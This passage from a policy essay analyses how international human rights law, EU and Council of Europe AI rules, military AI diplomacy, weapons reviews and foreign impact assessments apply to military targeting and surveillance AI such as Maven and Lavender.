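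The proportionality rule could hardly have protected the school in Minab. If an officer sincerely believed that the building was an empty part of a naval base, he would have expected few civilian deaths, and, as Just Security points out, the strike would have looked proportionate. The duty that mattered was precaution, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. Relying on records that were years out of date is difficult to reconcile with that duty, because the target was a fixed building and anyone with recent satellite images could see that it had become a school.

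AI may make the duty of precaution stricter. In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) explains that planners who use AI platforms choose which data the system draws on, and that the software can flag old data and call for a second check. If AI was involved, she argues, failing to set it up properly was itself a breach of the duty. Which precautions are feasible depends on the tools an army has, so an army that buys software able to compare old and new images in minutes can no longer claim it had no time to check them.

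Bo and Just Security disagree about whether anyone committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an attack on a civilian building is a war crime only if the attacker intended it. Just Security argues that an error from an old database is far from intent, and that dereliction of duty under American military law, which covers negligence, is a more realistic charge. Bo accepts that a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but thinks these failures were so obvious that it is hard to deny that the planners at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

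Both analyses came before the reports that commanders had bypassed alerts about old intelligence. Those reports strengthen Bo's argument. But the alerts were apparently general, and a prosecutor would have to show what a particular commander knew about this building. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so American officials would probably decide whether to prosecute.

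Customary law requires a state to investigate credible allegations of war crimes by its own forces. Just Security concludes that the Pentagon must also publish the results, but the rules it cites cover investigation and prosecution, and none clearly requires publication.

Families can't sue at the ICJ because only states can. Iran sued there after the USS *Vincennes* shot down its airliner, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families without admitting liability. Iran had relied on three treaties in which the United States consented to the court's jurisdiction, two on aviation and a 1955 treaty of friendship. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would end the friendship treaty. Iran has no equally clear way to sue over the school.

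### Whether human rights treaties apply abroad

The law of war offers little protection against surveillance, especially in countries at peace. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty that the United States ratified in 1992, forbids arbitrary interference with anyone's privacy. But under Article 2(1), a state owes the treaty's rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction".

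The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The US government thinks a person must meet both conditions. On this reading, the treaty gives a Kenyan in Nairobi no protection from an American agency. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, thinks either condition is enough, and that a state owes these rights to anyone within its "power or effective control", even abroad. In the 1981 case of Sergio López Burgos, a trade unionist whom Uruguayan agents had kidnapped in Buenos Aires, the committee called it unconscionable to let a state do things in another country that it may not do at home.

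The American reading fits the grammar and has some support in the treaty's history. In 1950, Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States in the negotiations, asked for the words about territory because Washington didn't want to guarantee these rights in countries its army occupied. But guaranteeing people's rights in another country is a much heavier duty than not violating them there. A literal reading would also make part of the treaty nearly pointless, since it includes a right to enter one's own country, which people mostly need when they are outside it. The committee has the better argument, and Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, reached a similar conclusion in a 2010 memo, but the government kept its old position.

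Even the UN Human Rights Committee's view leaves room for dispute about people whom a state can affect but doesn't detain. In 2018, the committee wrote that the right to life extends to people abroad whom military activities affect "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". That would cover a family whose house an AI system had recommended as a target for an air strike. In 2014, the committee had told the United States to respect people's privacy when conducting surveillance, regardless of their nationality or location.

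The committee can't enforce any of this. The United States hasn't let individuals complain to the committee, and the Senate ratified the ICCPR on the understanding that nobody could rely on it directly in American courts. Irion writes that the United States has accepted no binding and enforceable commitment that would limit mass surveillance with AI. The ICCPR does bind the United States, but it lacks enforcement.

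The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023). Joshua Wieder, an American living in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian living in Berlin, suspected that a British intelligence agency had intercepted their messages in bulk. A British tribunal refused to examine their complaints because they were outside the country. The British government argued that any harm to their privacy happened where they lived. The European court ruled for the two men, holding that any such harm happened in Britain, where the agency intercepted, searched and used the messages. The judges compared this to searching someone's home while they are away, which still interferes with their privacy.

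By this reasoning, a British agency that used a language model on a server in Britain to analyze a Kenyan's phone calls would have to respect her privacy. But the judges avoided the larger question of what a state owes people when it intercepts their messages abroad. An agency could perhaps escape the ruling by moving the equipment abroad. The ruling also doesn't bind the United States or Israel, which are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

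In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case brought by relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade, because it found that the victims were not within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. In 2025, the court took a broader view of jurisdiction and held Russia responsible for military attacks across Ukraine, but it may not apply that reasoning to a single air strike.

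National courts can also protect foreigners. In 2020, after complaints from foreign journalists and others, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the constitution's protection of private communications binds the German intelligence service even when it spies on foreigners in other countries. The court still allowed the service to collect foreign intelligence but required tighter limits and independent oversight. Parliament rewrote the law the following year.

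### The exemptions in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the world's most extensive AI law, doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If an army lends such a system to the police, the act applies to the police's use. The act also covers only systems that companies supply or governments use in the EU, or whose output people use there. So a European company that builds surveillance software solely for export can sell it to a foreign government without meeting the act's standards.

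EU governments justify the exemption on constitutional grounds, because the EU's treaties make national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The act's preamble also describes international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force, but the lack of international rules written for military AI weakens this argument. Governments also have practical reasons for the exemption, since an outside regulator would have to see secret systems and they don't want to accept limits that Russia hasn't accepted.

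The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States and Israel were among the first to sign. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", which repeats a limit in the organisation's founding statute. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

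Unlike the EU, the Council of Europe requires activities exempted from its AI convention on national security grounds to be consistent with "applicable international law", including human rights obligations. This helps foreigners only if those obligations apply abroad, so the American government can sign the convention and still hold that it has no such obligations to a Kenyan in Nairobi. The negotiators wanted countries outside Europe to join, and a stricter text would probably have kept the United States out.

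Irion wants to limit such exemptions to national defence and to exclude wars of aggression. She warns that the US government treats economic security as part of national security. A state that may decide for itself what the exemption covers could use it to spy on a foreign company's negotiating plans. Her limit would rule this out, but states would still disagree about who was the aggressor.

### Military AI diplomacy in 2026

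Governments have discussed military AI at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits' declarations are not legally binding. The table shows who supported them. It draws on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, and on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which lists the latest supporters.

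| Summit | States that endorsed the declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, 2023** | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, 2024** | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| **A Coruña, 2026** | 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five countries attended the summit in A Coruña in February 2026, but only 35 signed its declaration on military AI on the day. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the declaration contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. States would share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security".

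Russia, Israel and Iran are also missing from the Spanish list. France, Britain and Pakistan are the only nuclear powers on it. An expert commission set up under the summits had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the declaration leaves this out. RSIS isn't surprised by the omission, because every nuclear power voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

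The shortage of signatures had other causes. Some delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which states want responsible limits but don't want to be weaker than their adversaries. Trade agreements solve a similar dilemma through the threat of retaliation, which works because tariffs are public. But a state could remove the safeguards from its targeting software and go undetected for years.

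A second set of talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to start drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that kill without a human giving the final order. The United States was among the countries that opposed negotiating a ban. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots found it disappointing.

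Campaigners have good reason to be disappointed with the mandate for UN talks on autonomous weapons. It is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a news site's summary of a Guardian report. Any of the 128 parties can therefore block the text, as Russia blocked a stronger mandate. These states last banned a weapon in 1995, when they outlawed blinding lasers.

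States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere. Campaigners and supportive governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and most of the world's countries joined the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. They would probably stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons too, but it could still make such weapons harder to sell and to use alongside allies.

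Even a strong treaty requiring a human to give the final order would not have restricted the AI systems used in Iran and Gaza. Maven recommends targets and Lavender scored people, but in both cases a human approved the strike, if only after 20 seconds. Such a treaty would not regulate what that person is shown, how long they have to think, or how many civilians they may kill.

### Privacy safeguards on equal terms

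Irion's most immediate proposal is for the EU to insist, in its talks with the United States, that Europeans' data get the same safeguards as Americans'. The EU could enforce this itself, because the European Commission can suspend the arrangement that lets American companies receive Europeans' data, and the EU's highest court can strike it down, as it did with an earlier arrangement in 2020. Washington would agree because its companies need the data, which is also why it agreed to Executive Order 14086.

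European intelligence services would have to accept the same standard for Americans, which some of them would resist. People in countries with little to bargain with, such as Lesotho, would still gain nothing. The EU could ask for the same protection for every foreigner, much as trade agreements require a country to give all its partners the same tariff. This would be a larger concession for the United States, and the EU would have to give up something in return.

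Irion doesn't think such deals are enough. She wants binding multilateral rules requiring every state to respect the privacy of digital communications when it uses AI. Most states would gain, because their own citizens are foreigners whom other states can spy on. But suppose a state values what it learns from spying on foreigners at 10 and loses 4 from other states' spying. A treaty that ended both would leave it 6 worse off, so it would refuse to sign. The states with the best surveillance are probably in that position, just as a large country may come out ahead in a tariff war.

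National courts would be the most likely enforcers, since a treaty committee could only criticise. The German ruling of 2020 suggests that court enforcement can work in a country with independent judges and a constitution that lets foreigners bring complaints. Even a treaty limited to such countries would be worth having, because it would bind Britain, Germany and France, for example, when they buy the same AI tools as the Pentagon.

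### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by this article, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of its weapons.

It isn't clear that the article covers Maven or Lavender, because a program that suggests targets doesn't fire anything. The broader reading, that it does cover them, is more sensible because software that determines whom an army attacks, and how fast, is part of its method of warfare even if it runs on an ordinary laptop. States could settle the point by announcing that they will review such software.

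Software also changes after its legal review. Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven in the months after the Minab strike, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release. A lawyer who reviewed the system may know little about the version in use months later. A workable rule might require a new review whenever the underlying model, the data sources or the kinds of target change, but not after every repair.

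Nobody outside the state enforces Article 36. The state's own lawyers carry out the review and usually keep it secret. Many of the treaty's parties have never shown that they have a review procedure. Hegseth's dismissal of the military's top lawyers shows how easily a government can weaken a check that depends on its own staff. Allies could do more to enforce the article by refusing to share data or fight alongside a system until they have seen its review.

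States have selfish reasons to carry out these reviews. An army doesn't want to spend billions on a weapon that its allies consider illegal, or to expose its soldiers to prosecution. But a review determines only whether the law would forbid a system's use, so a system could pass and still do a great deal of lawful harm to outsiders.

### Assessing foreign effects before a purchase

Korinek and Balwit's idea of an impact assessment could cover this lawful harm, and there is an American precedent for extending one abroad. On 4 January 1979, President Carter issued *Executive Order 12114* (National Archives, 1979), which told federal agencies to consider the environmental effects abroad of their major actions. It covers significant harm to the environment of a country that is not taking part in the action with the United States or otherwise involved in it, a description very close to that of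 a third country.

Another feature of the order worth copying is that an action counts as significant if it does significant environmental harm, even when the agency believes its overall effect on the environment is beneficial. Officials therefore can't offset one group's losses with another's gains. The Department of Defense's *Requirements for Environmental Considerations*, which implement the order, go by the location of the harm rather than that of the action. Once officials decide that a review is necessary, they generally may not go ahead with the harmful action until the review is complete.

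The order's exemptions include armed conflict, intelligence activities, arms transfers, most export approvals, and anything the president or a cabinet officer directs when national security or the national interest is involved. The order also defines the environment as natural and physical, excluding social and economic effects, so it wouldn't cover the purchase of a targeting system or a propaganda tool even without the exemptions. Foreign governments take no part in the Pentagon's reviews of harm to uninvolved countries, and nobody can sue over a breach of the order.

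Carter's 1979 order seems to be still in force, though with less support than it used to have. The Pentagon's rules were still listed in August 2026, and the Environmental Protection Agency's rules, in its *Purpose and policy*, were still listed in June. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a different Carter order, from 1977, that had led to common rules for domestic environmental reviews, according to the California Attorney General's *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026). The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which advised agencies on the 1979 order, has withdrawn its guidance, *Environmental Effects Abroad of Major Federal Actions* (1979).

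On 25 June 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to revise its procedures for environmental reviews at home and abroad. The agency would generally ignore "geographically remote" effects in the environmental statements it prepares under domestic law, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Narrows NEPA Analysis for Climate Impacts*. A similar test for AI would exclude most harm to outsiders.

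A clause in Trump's January 2025 order, reproduced in a court filing from the legal advocacy group Public Justice (2026), requires agencies to report the global effects of their actions "separately from" domestic costs and benefits, in order to put Americans' interests first. This might unintentionally help, because a separate figure for harm abroad, H in the decision rule, would let readers see how little weight the government gives it. But the clause applies only "whenever" an agency evaluates these effects, so an agency can avoid producing the figure by not evaluating them.

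A useful version of this assessment for AI would require the buyer, before signing, to identify who abroad might be harmed, whether by error or by intended use, and explain how it would learn of that harm. Maven's assessment could have covered what happens when a database entry is ten years old. An assessment of the vaccine campaign would have had to include Filipinos who stayed unvaccinated.

Congress would be the best enforcer in the United States. It could withhold funding for a system until an inspector with a security clearance had confirmed that the assessment was complete. Foreigners couldn't comment on a secret system, but someone could argue on their behalf. The American surveillance court already appoints outside lawyers with clearances to argue for privacy in some of its secret cases. This would give foreigners less of a say than Benvenisti thinks governments owe them, but most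 have no say in these decisions now.

A government that cared only about its own people might still agree to the assessment, because it would also identify blowback and damage to allies. The main objection is delay, and urgent wartime purchases would need a shorter procedure, with a full assessment afterwards. Cost is a minor objection. One per cent of the Pentagon's 2027 request for Maven and a related system would be $23 million, more than three times the reported budget of the Pentagon's whole programme for reducing civilian harm.
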